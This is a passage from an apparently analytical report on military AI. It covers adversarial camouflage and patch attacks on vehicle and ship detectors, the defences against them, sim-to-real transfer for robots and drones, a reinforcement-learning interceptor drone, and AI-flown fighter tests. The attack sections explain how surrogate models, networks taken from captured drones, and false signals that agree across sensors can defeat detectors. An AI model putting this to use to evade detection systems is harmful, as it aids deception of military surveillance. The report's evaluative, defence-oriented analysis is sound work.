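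Most computed patterns are gaudy enough that a soldier would notice them even if they fooled the network. Several papers from 2026 describe attempts to make them look like ordinary camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts the design to fixed palettes and splinter-like shapes, and reports that several modern detectors detected fewer people. It presents the patterns as a tool for red teams. *VFACamou* (2026), which addresses hiding people from reconnaissance drones, criticises earlier research for working mostly with flat images and neglecting changes in light, scale and viewpoint.

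*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method that repaints vehicles in existing photographs to match their surroundings. The paper reports that the effect carries over to unfamiliar detectors and to physical objects. However, the method does not model the vehicle's materials or three-dimensional shape, so an edited photograph does not show how to paint the sides that are out of view.

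### RAND's case for a smaller threat

In RAND's 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks designed to hide objects threaten US defence systems less than academic research implies. They say attackers need too much knowledge, can rarely get the attack to work in the field and usually have cheaper ways to deceive. The team tested attacks on AI that analyses camera images, radar images and intercepted speech in an imagined near-future search for one valuable enemy asset. They left decoys for later work, so their conclusion doesn't cover attempts to make a network detect tanks that aren't there.

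For the camera test, a drone filmed a Jeep in scrub and high desert from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team computed patterns with full knowledge of three detectors. The patterns cut detection to almost zero when inserted digitally, but the printed ones stopped working once the drone rose above about 100 feet (30 metres). Even at that height, the published examples show detectors splitting the Jeep into two objects, a milder failure than missing it.

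Du and colleagues got results from twice that height, so 30 metres is not a general limit. But they knew the location and viewpoint in advance, while the Jeep drove through changing terrain. The RAND detectors were also less suited to the scene, since two had not been designed for desert and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a pattern.

Zhang and colleagues infer that an attacker would need patterns the size of football fields to fool distant surveillance aircraft, and that a moving vehicle could not carry a working pattern. Their argument is more convincing for an aircraft 250 kilometres away than for a small drone at 50 metres. Even for the aircraft, whether a pattern can work depends on how many pixels the vehicle fills in the image. A lens strong enough for a network to recognise the vehicle may also resolve a coarse pattern painted across it.

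The team adds that if an attack works on 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video, often enough to follow it. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so correct detections could come in a burst, followed by a long gap.

The measured evidence for simpler methods of deception comes from speech. Speaker-identification software was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings. A computed audio attack lowered its accuracy to 70 per cent, while static lowered it to 56 per cent and a reduced sampling rate to 32 per cent. But the comparison was unfavourable to the computed attack, which had been designed against transcription software, not speaker identification.

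The study includes no equivalent comparison between a computed pattern and an ordinary net on a vehicle. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) provides part of what such a comparison needs: a test set of real military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral camouflage, which is meant to work at other wavelengths as well as in visible light. Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground in which the vehicles stay clearly visible, so they can be used to test whether a net makes a neural network confuse two types of vehicle, but not whether it hides a vehicle from a drone overhead.

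### Surrogate models and captured drones

RAND's own data are the strongest evidence against the argument that attackers need detailed knowledge of their target. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple network on CIFAR-10 images to 73 per cent accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the network cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker with neither the training data nor the design trained a substitute network, called a surrogate, and altered pictures to fool it. Those pictures lowered the original network's accuracy to 18 per cent. When the team blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the attack lowered the original network's accuracy to 20 per cent.

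This was an easy test for the attacker, who could change every pixel in the file. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any two networks trained on it turn out alike. Images of a missile launcher from two countries' sensors would probably differ more than CIFAR-10 images do.

Patterns transfer less reliably between detectors. Du and colleagues cite studies in which patterns computed against YOLOv2 worked poorly on its successor, YOLOv3, and on Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. Attackers can respond by designing a pattern against several detectors at once. DARPA's web page on *GARD*, its programme on deception, describes a general trend towards attacks that need less and less knowledge of their target.

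An enemy that captures equipment could design attacks without a surrogate model. A small drone carries its network on board, and some drones will come down on the enemy's side. If the enemy can extract the network from the wreck, it has the full knowledge that Du and colleagues assumed. They justify that assumption by citing reverse engineering and the use of open-source detectors. When developers fine-tune a public network, much of its design is already public.

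Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models and switching to a new one after a theft. They split the training data into three parts to train three independent models, and each model was weaker because it had less data. Under the surrogate attack, these models were right 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data. Replacing a stolen model makes sense only if a full theft is likely or training data is plentiful, and data on military vehicles rarely is.

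Still, a vehicle crew cannot learn from a stolen network how high the next drone will fly or what the light will be. RAND's argument about knowledge looks weak for small drones, but its argument about uncontrolled viewing conditions still holds, and the Jeep test supports it directly.

### Training against patches and finding them

Du and colleagues and the RAND team attacked detectors that had not been adversarially trained, so their field tests cannot show whether adversarial training would have helped. The evidence on that question comes from simulations and recorded data.

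The RAND radar experiment had an encouraging result against a simple, known attack. The team added the simulated echo of a corner reflector, a small metal shape that strongly reflects radar, to the centre of vehicles in radar images. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. After retraining on images with reflectors, it scored 56 per cent. But the reflector looked much the same every time, and the team did not redesign the attack after retraining.

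In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) found a much smaller benefit from adversarial training. They used data from an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates off the English coast. Their patches made the boat's camera-based detector report ships that did not exist. They measured the squared error of the detector's confidence, so a false ship reported with a confidence of 0.5 counts as an error of 0.25. The ordinary detector's average error was 0.25. After the team added 197 adversarial patches to its training data, the average error fell to 0.20, but the detector became slightly less accurate on normal images.

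That was a weak form of adversarial training, because the team never recomputed the 197 patches as the network changed. Recomputing them throughout training might work better.

A separate program could instead look for suspicious patterns and remove them before the image reaches the detector. Woo and Lee cite a method by Jing and colleagues that does this without prior knowledge of the attack. They also cite a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who found that accuracy in locating patches does not reliably predict how well a defence works. One likely reason is that removing a patch from the image does not restore the roof underneath. In Woo and Lee's test, random coverings alone cut detection from 56 to 20 per cent, so a car with a blanked-out roof could also go undetected.

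A suspicious patch is still useful information because someone must have put it there, so the software could pass the image to a person instead of trying to repair it. This defence is weaker against patterns that resemble normal army camouflage, since every vehicle in a convoy may legitimately have a similar pattern.

### Combining several sensors

A printed pattern that fools a camera would not normally fool a radar. Walter and colleagues built a defence on this idea. Their boat has a camera, a radar and a receiver for the radio messages in which ships broadcast their identity, position and size. A separate network examines each sensor's display. The system checks whether the sensors agree that a ship is there, whether the positions match and whether the size on the radar fits the size in the broadcast. Each passed check raises the system's confidence in that contact by a fixed amount, and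 each failed check lowers it.

The table gives the average squared error for false contacts, where zero means that the system placed no confidence in them.

| Attack | Single-sensor networks | Combined sensors | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| Small changes across the image | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (image compression) |
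| One false radio or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |

Combining sensors stopped every attack that affected only one of them, but helped much less when the attacker produced false evidence that agreed across sensors. In the second row, where the attack targeted the radar and radio networks together, simple image compression beat the combined system on average, though less consistently. Walter and colleagues write that more false signals improve the system's defence by giving it more to check. Their figures fit this only between three and five false signals, because the error was already zero with one.

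These figures come from controlled experiments, although the data came from real voyages and the team also ran demonstrations at sea. Every attack in the experiments made nonexistent ships appear, whereas a vehicle crew wants to keep a real vehicle from being detected.

The same rule could suppress detections of real objects that are hidden from some sensors. Suppose each failed check subtracts 0.3 from a detection's confidence. A false ship that the camera detects with a confidence of 0.5 fails two checks and correctly drops to zero. But a real tank that the radar detects with the same confidence would fail the same two checks if paint hid it from the camera, since tanks broadcast nothing, and it would also drop to zero. Developers would need a rule that treats a missing detection as a warning. The Plymouth system shows low scores to the operator instead of deleting the contact, so a person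 could still investigate.

Sensors can also fail together without any attacker. In 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her previous track each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues, who examined the crash, conclude that a majority vote between sensors may not be enough and recommend that systems keep a record of each object even when its label changes. That would also help the drone, since a pattern that fools it from one angle may fail a second later.

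### What GARD produced

DARPA (2019) said it started its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. The reflector test shows this problem, because retraining defeated that reflector but an enemy would then try a different attack.

The programme's best-documented products are tools such as Armory, a testbed in which researchers run their defences against known attacks in set scenarios, then vary the scenarios to see whether the protection holds (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD and that the programme developed further. The library covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, and attempts to copy a model or extract information from it. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from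 trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

A common testbed makes it harder for developers to claim success by testing against an attack they chose themselves, a problem that AutoAttack addressed for image classifiers. But a recorded scenario does not reproduce field conditions such as a muddy hull under a low sun. There appears to be no public final evaluation of how much GARD's defences protect a military detector in the field. DARPA has since started SABER, a programme to build a red team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions.

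## Transfer experiments with ground robots and small drones

Researchers prefer to compare policies in simulation because real trials are slow and expensive. This makes sense only if the policies that do best in simulation also do best in reality.

### Whether simulator scores predict real ones

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed a way to measure this, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Researchers run $n$ policies in both settings and record the simulated score $s_i$ and the real score $r_i$ of each. The coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists:

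$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar{r})^2}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages. A value near 1 means that better simulated scores go with better real ones, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores are no guide.

The correlation coefficient between simulated and real results measures something different from the simulation-to-reality gap. Suppose three drone policies keep the vehicle they are tracking in view in 50, 40 and 30 per cent of real flights. One simulator gives them 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Its gap is 40 points for every policy, but the coefficient is 1, so developers who trust it will choose the best policy. A second simulator gives them 38, 40 and 42 per cent. The average gap falls to 8 points, but developers who trust this simulator will choose the worst policy, because the coefficient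 is −1.

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles. They made a 3D scan of the room and ran the same trials in the digital copy. With three layouts, five routes and three repeats, this came to 405 real trials and 405 simulated ones. The real trials took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

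With the simulator settings of a public 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly every policy reached its goal almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in a different order in simulation than in reality.

Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and some policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best settings raised the coefficient for success to 0.844 and cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five.

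The coefficient of 0.844 is probably optimistic, because the team chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine policies and the same room. This is similar to tuning a radar classifier on its test images. The estimate is also imprecise because with only nine policies, by the usual approximation, it is compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.97.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that correlation can also mislead when policies have similar real success rates, because the coefficient becomes unstable. It discusses measures that compare only the rankings, and one that penalises a wrong ranking according to how much real performance is lost. The last suits a developer who has to pick one policy, because confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm.

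Later studies found high correlations between simulated and real performance when the simulation closely copied the real test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations designed to mirror the robot's actual tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 on picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain. An army could simulate its own test range just as closely, but it could seldom get the scans needed to simulate enemy-held woodland.

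### Better transfer from a simpler simulator

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found a case where making the simulator more realistic worsened transfer instead of improving it, as would be expected. They trained policies to guide Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to a goal in an unfamiliar building. Once a second, the policy uses a depth image to choose a speed and direction.

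The detailed version of the simulation calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simple version had no working legs and moved the body straight to where the chosen velocity would take it. The team tested the policies in an office lobby without further training, making 15 runs with each type of policy. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

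| Training simulation | Success in simulation (%) | Success in the lobby (%) | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, Habitat simulator | 60 | 40 | 41.2 |
| Detailed, iGibson simulator | 20 | about 67 | 12.9 |
| Simple, Habitat simulator | 93 | 100 | 3.1 |

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. First, the simple simulation ran much faster. In a comparison on another robot, policies trained in it practised for 500 million steps in three days, while those trained in the detailed simulation practised for 50 million in seven. Second, the policies from the detailed simulations had adapted to the quirks of one simulator. One group of these policies succeeded in about 50 per cent of trials in its own simulator and 22 per cent in the other, although both simulators used the same underlying physics engine.

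The experiment does not separate the effects of fidelity and practice, because both changed together. A detailed simulator that ran ten times faster might have produced equally good policies. The lobby test also covered only five routes in one building, so the 100 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how well the policies would work elsewhere.

The winning simulator was crude only in how it modelled movement. Its images came from more than 1,000 detailed scans of real interiors. When the team added movement errors based on 6,000 measurements of the real Spot, the success rate stayed at 100 per cent and the robot took shorter paths. Realism therefore helped when it was easy to add and based on measurements of the real robot.

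Leaving the legs out of the simulation worked because Spot's own controller, built by Boston Dynamics, turns velocity commands into steps, so the policy does not have to. A good autopilot similarly handles a drone's low-level control. Developers could therefore use a simple simulator to train a policy that decides where to fly, but a policy that commands the motors directly needs a simulator that models them. Truong and colleagues accept that high-fidelity simulation is essential for walking controllers and for handling objects precisely.

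### Where detailed simulation helps

Realistic movement in simulation matters more when the robot moves fast. Kadian's robot stopped after each action, so it had time to compute the next one. A robot that keeps moving while its network computes has to choose an action for where it will be when the computation ends. *Learning to Navigate Efficiently and Precisely in Real Environments* (2024) argues that this requires a realistic motion model in training. Its policy makes three decisions a second, and its simulator updates the robot's movement 30 times a second.

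In the lobby test, Spot's top speed was half a metre per second, at which it would travel 17 centimetres during a delay of a third of a second. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 5 metres in the same time and could hit a tree that was still several metres away when it took its last picture.

Training requires many varied trials, so the simulator's speed matters, while testing requires it to rank a few policies correctly. When Kadian and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the triangles from the digital copy of their room, the correlation coefficient between simulated and real performance fell by 23 per cent. *WorldComposer* (2026), which builds detailed digital versions of real scenes, reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success on three tasks. Developers can reasonably train policies in a fast, crude simulator and compare them in a slow, detailed one.

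Real data can make up for some of what a simulator lacks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a project that trained robots on real demonstrations and simulated data together. Average success across six real tasks rose from 45 to 83 per cent. According to the survey, success under carefully matched conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested places, and researchers should report how much real-world adaptation each result required.

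### DARPA's TIAMAT programme

DARPA's Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT) programme trains agents in many crude simulators. Its manager, Alvaro Velasquez, told Army Technology that an agent trained in a high-fidelity simulator overfits to it, and that in the real world "nothing looks exactly like what you modelled/simulated". DARPA hopes to cut transfer time from weeks or months to a single day.

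In their full hypothesis, Noorani and colleagues propose using many low-fidelity simulations together with a limited number of high-fidelity ones, linked by shared meanings they call semantic anchors. Doors differ in shape, colour and handle, but all give access to a room, so an agent that has learned what doors are for in one simulator can use that knowledge in another. For the drone, a road might be a grey line in one simulator and a muddy track in another, but in both it is where a vehicle is likely to go.

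The programme has two phases of 18 months, each with a competition. In the first, teams transfer agents from one simulator to another. They receive several basic simulators in advance, and at the event they have an hour to explore unfamiliar simulated environments, both indoor and outdoor. The organisers then give the agent a new task in words. Possible measures include how long the team took to adapt its system and whether the agent found the right objects in the right places.

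The second phase moves to hardware, and the teams are to use the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, at a location the organisers keep secret beforehand. Each team gets eight hours to practise on the terrain and adjust its system. A mission might be to search a disaster scene and report the position of every injured person in a blue shirt. A separate contest with autonomous racing cars tests how quickly systems adapt to changes, such as in the tyres' grip on the track.

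Eight hours of practice on site is short enough for a military planning cycle, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Noorani and colleagues define transfer from abstract models as doing a task in the real world without testing there first. A robot that succeeds after practising on site could have succeeded because of the practice. To test the hypothesis about simulators, the organisers would also need teams that train on one detailed simulator with the same computing resources and practice time.

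The programme has supported published research. For example, it was one of several funders of *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), a paper on robots that share control with a human operator. There appear to be no public results from the final robot test, so TIAMAT's central claim remains a hypothesis.

### What an abstract simulator leaves out

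In an experiment outside the programme, Deng, Li and Hanna (2026, *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*) trained policies for NAO, a small two-legged robot, in a simulator that treated it as a point sliding over a flat floor. The two tasks were walking through a maze without touching the walls and kicking a ball into a goal.

Such a simulator discards information that the policy needs. A NAO that stands firmly and one that is about to topple after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity, but they need different commands. The recent past helps to tell them apart, because the unsteady robot has just turned. Deng and colleagues therefore correct the simulator with a network that has a memory:

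1. Run the real robot and record its positions and commands.
2. For each recorded step, put the simulated point in the same position, give it the same command and note where it goes.
3. Train the network to predict the real next position from the simulated one and the history so far. It must also predict the reward and its own next internal state, which encourages it to remember whatever matters for the task.
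4. Train the policy in the corrected simulator.

The table gives the success rates on the real robot. Each figure averages 60 trials.

| Method | Maze (%) | Ball (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, no correction | 27 | 7 |
| Random variation of the robot's actions | 33 | 12 |
| COMPASS, a stronger randomisation method | 50 | 40 |
| Correction with real data | 73 | 56 |

Spot succeeded every time after training in a similarly crude simulator, while the uncorrected NAO usually failed. Spot probably did better because it follows velocity commands accurately, whereas NAO slips and responds late, so modelling the robot as a point moving over a floor is less realistic for NAO.

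A simulator can also leave out too much. In a simulated test with a humanoid, Deng and colleagues first trained policies on a model without information about arms, torso or balance. Runs with the uncorrected and randomised policies ended within 63 time steps. Every method became more stable when the model included the whole body. The work supports only part of DARPA's hypothesis, because the choice of what to leave out mattered and the best results needed real data. However, the team recorded only 50 real runs for the maze, which could well fit into eight hours of practice.

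### Drone racing

Racing is a harder test of control because a small delay or error at high speed can cause a crash. The best-known result is Swift, a quadcopter that flies through a series of gates using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*).

Its developers first trained a policy in simulation and flew it on the real course, where external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. The recordings showed that the drone's own estimate of its position was slightly wrong and that its real movements differed from the simulated ones. The team fitted a statistical model to each error, added both models to the simulator and continued the training there. Unlike ordinary system identification, this method can capture effects that the simulator's designers left out, if those effects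 appear in the recordings.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025, in Abu Dhabi, a drone from Delft University of Technology also beat former champions, using a single forward-facing camera and a network that commanded the motors directly. Both are achievements in control and fast perception, but the drones had very little need to choose goals because the gates did not move and the developers knew the course.

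### A fixed-wing interceptor

An interceptor drone has no course to learn. van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, built one from a 2.9-kilogram model aircraft, a cheap camera and a small onboard computer. Three programs run in sequence:

1. A detector looks for the target in the camera image and draws a box around it.
2. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a prediction of how the target moves, turns the boxes into an estimate of its position and speed. It keeps predicting when the detector loses the target.
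3. The policy takes this estimate and the aircraft's own motion and sets the throttle and control surfaces, up to 50 times a second.

A single camera cannot measure distance directly, so the system works it out from the target's apparent size. With an assumed wingspan $W$ of 1.7 metres, an apparent width of $w$ pixels and a camera constant $f$ of about 1,108 pixels,

$$\text{distance} = \frac{f\,W}{w}.$$

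A target 19 pixels wide is therefore about 100 metres away.

The team flew the aircraft three times to measure its aerodynamics, but the model fitted the data only moderately well. They varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30 per cent in training instead of improving the model. They also made the simulated detector lose the target for several frames in a row, since a filter can easily bridge single missing frames. Training began with slow, nearby targets and moved to a harder stage whenever the policy intercepted 75 per cent of them.

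### Separating control from perception

In the first flights, the interceptor struggled to keep a moving aircraft in view, and the team could not tell whether the cause was poor control by the policy or bad data from the detector.

To test whether the detector was causing the misses, the researchers replaced it with a script that calculated the box a perfect detector would have drawn, using the coordinates of an imaginary target and the interceptor's own position and attitude. The filter and the policy ran exactly as before. If the aircraft still missed, the detector could not be the cause.

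One fault lay in the onboard software rather than in the policy or the detector. In early tests, the software delivered telemetry, the aircraft's readings of its own motion, 10 to 20 times a second, but the policy had trained with 40 to 50 readings a second. At 25 metres per second, the aircraft moves half a metre between readings at 50 a second and 2.5 metres at 10 a second. If it is also rolling at 100 degrees per second, its bank angle can be up to 2 degrees out of date at the faster rate and 10 degrees at the slower one, so the policy corrects a bank that has already changed. More training in the old simulator would not have helped, because its readings always arrived on time. The team matched the rates and called this one of the project's key insights.

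A second mismatch came from an early policy's clock input, which gave the time since the start of the engagement. Engagements in training were short, but on the real aircraft the software ran continuously while a person switched its control on and off. The clock soon passed any value from training, and the policy became unpredictable. The team removed the input, which the policy did not need.

After these repairs, the interceptor flew against three kinds of target.

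| Target | Detector used | Attempts | Counted as interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | No | 6 | 5 |
| Virtual, moving at 8 metres per second | No | 8 | 4 |
| Real aircraft | Yes | 6 | 3 |

With the moving virtual target, the closest pass was 0.3 metres. Two attempts missed by more than the permitted 3 metres. The team stopped the other two when the interceptor turned away, probably because the filter had produced an impossible estimate of the target's position. Perception could therefore fail at the filter even with a perfect detector. The team could not explain the one failure against a stationary target because it had not recorded the filter's output on that flight. Feeding the target's true position straight to the policy would distinguish between the two remaining possible causes.

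### Three interceptions of a real aircraft

The real target was an aircraft of the same model, which flew a rectangular route at a height of 90 metres while its pilot made evasive turns. A person aimed the interceptor and switched on the policy once the detector found something. Both pilots took over near the end to prevent a collision.

The three successes may not meet the 3-metre limit that the team used for virtual targets. The target's flight recorder failed 17 seconds after launch, so the exact distances are unknown. From the target's size in the video, van Hamersveld and colleagues estimate 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The aircraft may have come closer just after the last two pictures, because the interceptor passed underneath. The flights show that the policy can approach an evading aircraft, but not that it would reliably have hit one. Even if all three count as successes, three out of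 six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

On the first attempt, the interceptor chased a bird or another aircraft, which people on the ground had also mistaken for the target. The simulated detector often lost its target but never reported a false one, so the policy had no training on false detections. The policy kept flying normally even after several seconds without a detection. This helps when a real target briefly disappears, but an enemy could exploit it with a decoy.

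After the flights, the team found that an error in their simulator had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. They take the successful flights as evidence that the policy is robust. The flights support that conclusion for this error, which made training harder than the real task. But a simulator that made turning too easy could have produced a policy that commands turns the aircraft cannot make.

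The flights also do not show whether a learned policy was necessary, because the team did not fly the two classical guidance methods it had compared with the policy in simulation. In those simulations, the policy intercepted 78 per cent of strongly manoeuvring targets, while the classical methods intercepted 54 and 62 per cent. Against fast targets that flew straight, one of the classical methods intercepted 92 per cent and the policy 70 per cent.

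### Known courses and cooperative targets

The interceptor's target flew at roughly 54 kilometres per hour, much slower than the strike drones that motivated the project. Van Hamersveld and colleagues say those drones fly at more than 250 kilometres per hour, at heights of one to two kilometres. The interceptor can reach about 144 kilometres per hour, so it could not catch such a drone from behind and would have to meet it from the front or side. In simulation, the policy's success rate was 83 per cent from behind, 58 per cent head-on and 47 per cent at an angle of 45 degrees.

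A head-on approach also leaves less time to correct errors. At those speeds the two aircraft would close at about 109 metres per second. One of the team's simulated engagements assumed a detector delay of 0.06 seconds. During that delay the aircraft would get 6.5 metres closer, more than twice the permitted miss. The filter would have to predict the target's movement accurately to compensate for the delay.

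The target's size was known as well. The system would place an enemy drone with a 3.4-metre wingspan at 50 metres when it was really at 100. The policy might still steer correctly, since the direction would be right, but the flights did not test this.

Racing also differs from military use because Swift's developers could record its errors on the course where it would compete, then train it in a simulator corrected for that course. The small drone could practise like this over its own side's territory, but not over the wood where it will look for armoured vehicles. TIAMAT's secret test site is closer to military conditions, but teams still have a day to practise there, and nobody hides the objects the robot has to find.

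None of these opponents had long to study the policy either. The pilot of the target aircraft had only six attempts. Testers could look for weaknesses as KataGo's attackers did, by training a simulated target to escape the interceptor's policy. A pilot could then fly the resulting manoeuvres to see whether they also work in the air.

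## Flight tests of AI agents on combat aircraft

AI agents have controlled real fighter aircraft in at least seven sets of test flights since December 2022. Most of the American flights used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. Other tests used F-16s from the regular fleet or, in Europe, the Swedish Gripen E.

The tests differ in how much of the combat was real. An agent flying a real jet against a simulated enemy has to cope with real aerodynamics and engine behaviour, but not with real sensors or an opposing pilot who does something unexpected. The table covers the tests for which these details are public.

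| Test | Aircraft | Opponent | Agent's data on the opponent | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Simulated F-16s flown by software or a pilot | Exact values from the simulator | Simulated gun |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| X-62A, 2023 | Real | Real F-16 with a pilot | "Perfect" information, no live sensors | Simulated |
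| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Real | Real Gripen | The jet's own sensors, according to one report | Recommended shots only |
| Have Remy on the X-62A, autumn 2025 | Real | Simulated missile | Simulated | None of its own |
| HAVE HEAT on the X-62A, April 2026 | Real | Real T-38 training jet | Live infrared sensor | None reported |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | Real | None reported | None reported | None reported |

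### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. The programme began with a contest between eight teams in a simulator. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator, programmed the first opponents and evaluated the entries, according to the laboratory's article *AlphaDogfight Trials*. In August 2020, the winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, also defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator.

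*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the Lockheed Martin agent that finished second in the trials. It combined three separately trained policies. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, and the other two went for shots from any direction, one more cautiously than the other. A fourth policy chose between them ten times a second. The agent trained against 30 different opponents and copies of itself, facing the more difficult ones more often. In the final event, it beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course in all five fights.

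Five wins out of five against one pilot are compatible with any true win rate above about 48 per cent. The simulator also gave the agent information that no pilot has. Fifty times a second, the agent received the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, without sensor noise. Attitude is especially useful because an aircraft has to bank before it turns, so an agent that receives the exact bank angle can start to follow a turn before the opponent's path has visibly changed. Nobody measured how much of the agent's advantage came from this information.

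The simulated gun also made hits easier than a real one would. It did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the aircraft's nose. With a real gun, the agent has to aim ahead of a moving target. If shells average 900 metres a second, they take about a second to cover 3,000 feet, and a target crossing at 200 metres a second moves 200 metres in that time. The simulated cone is only about 32 metres wide at that distance. An agent that points straight at a crossing aircraft would therefore score a hit in the contest but miss with a real gun.

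Pope and colleagues also found that results from the same simulation could depend on the computer running it. Given the same inputs on a different type of graphics processor, the same network produced outputs that differed by about 0.000001. Over thousands of decisions, these differences grew enough to turn some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The team reduced the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two. A single fight is poor evidence of skill if so small a change can reverse the result, though the agent was not necessarily worse on the second processor, since results changed in both directions.

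### First flights on the X-62A

In early December 2022, four teams loaded their agents into the X-62A and flew it several times over several days. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights against simulated adversaries from varied starting conditions, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. DARPA skipped its planned initial tests on small-scale aircraft and estimates that this saved at least a year.

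These flights mainly tested whether an agent could control a real jet after training on a simulated one. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. He did not say what the differences were or how large they were.

A simulated adversary is useful at this stage because it can't collide with anyone and can start every fight from the same position. Engineers can therefore fly a scenario, run it again in the simulator and look for where the two diverge. But the adversary can only do what its programmers or its training prepared it to do.

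### Dogfights with crewed F-16s

In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against F-16s flown by human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the ACE team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, with the jets coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in about 1.1 seconds. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

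The 21 flights are good evidence that a learned policy can fly close to another aircraft under supervision, but weak evidence of fighting skill, because Kohler does not report who won. The software changed by an average of about 4,800 lines per flight, so the agent and the software around it may have differed considerably between the first flight and the last. A clean record over 21 flights would give more confidence if the same program had flown all of them.

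Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes how it trained and tested its agents in *Autonomy for the World*. The agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day in a league of ever stronger opponents. The company then tested them in a high-fidelity simulator, on real aircraft hardware and in supervised flights. To judge an agent ready to fly, it set benchmarks of killing the opponent in more than 90 per cent of offensive matches and dying in fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones. The company does not publish the results from the flights.

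In early flights, the pilots in the cockpit found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule that limits closing speed according to distance, and the engineers added it to the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The company presents this as an example of how simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one", but more accurate physics in the simulator might not have solved the problem. Developers decide how many points a simulated agent loses for a dangerous approach, and they had apparently set the penalty too low.

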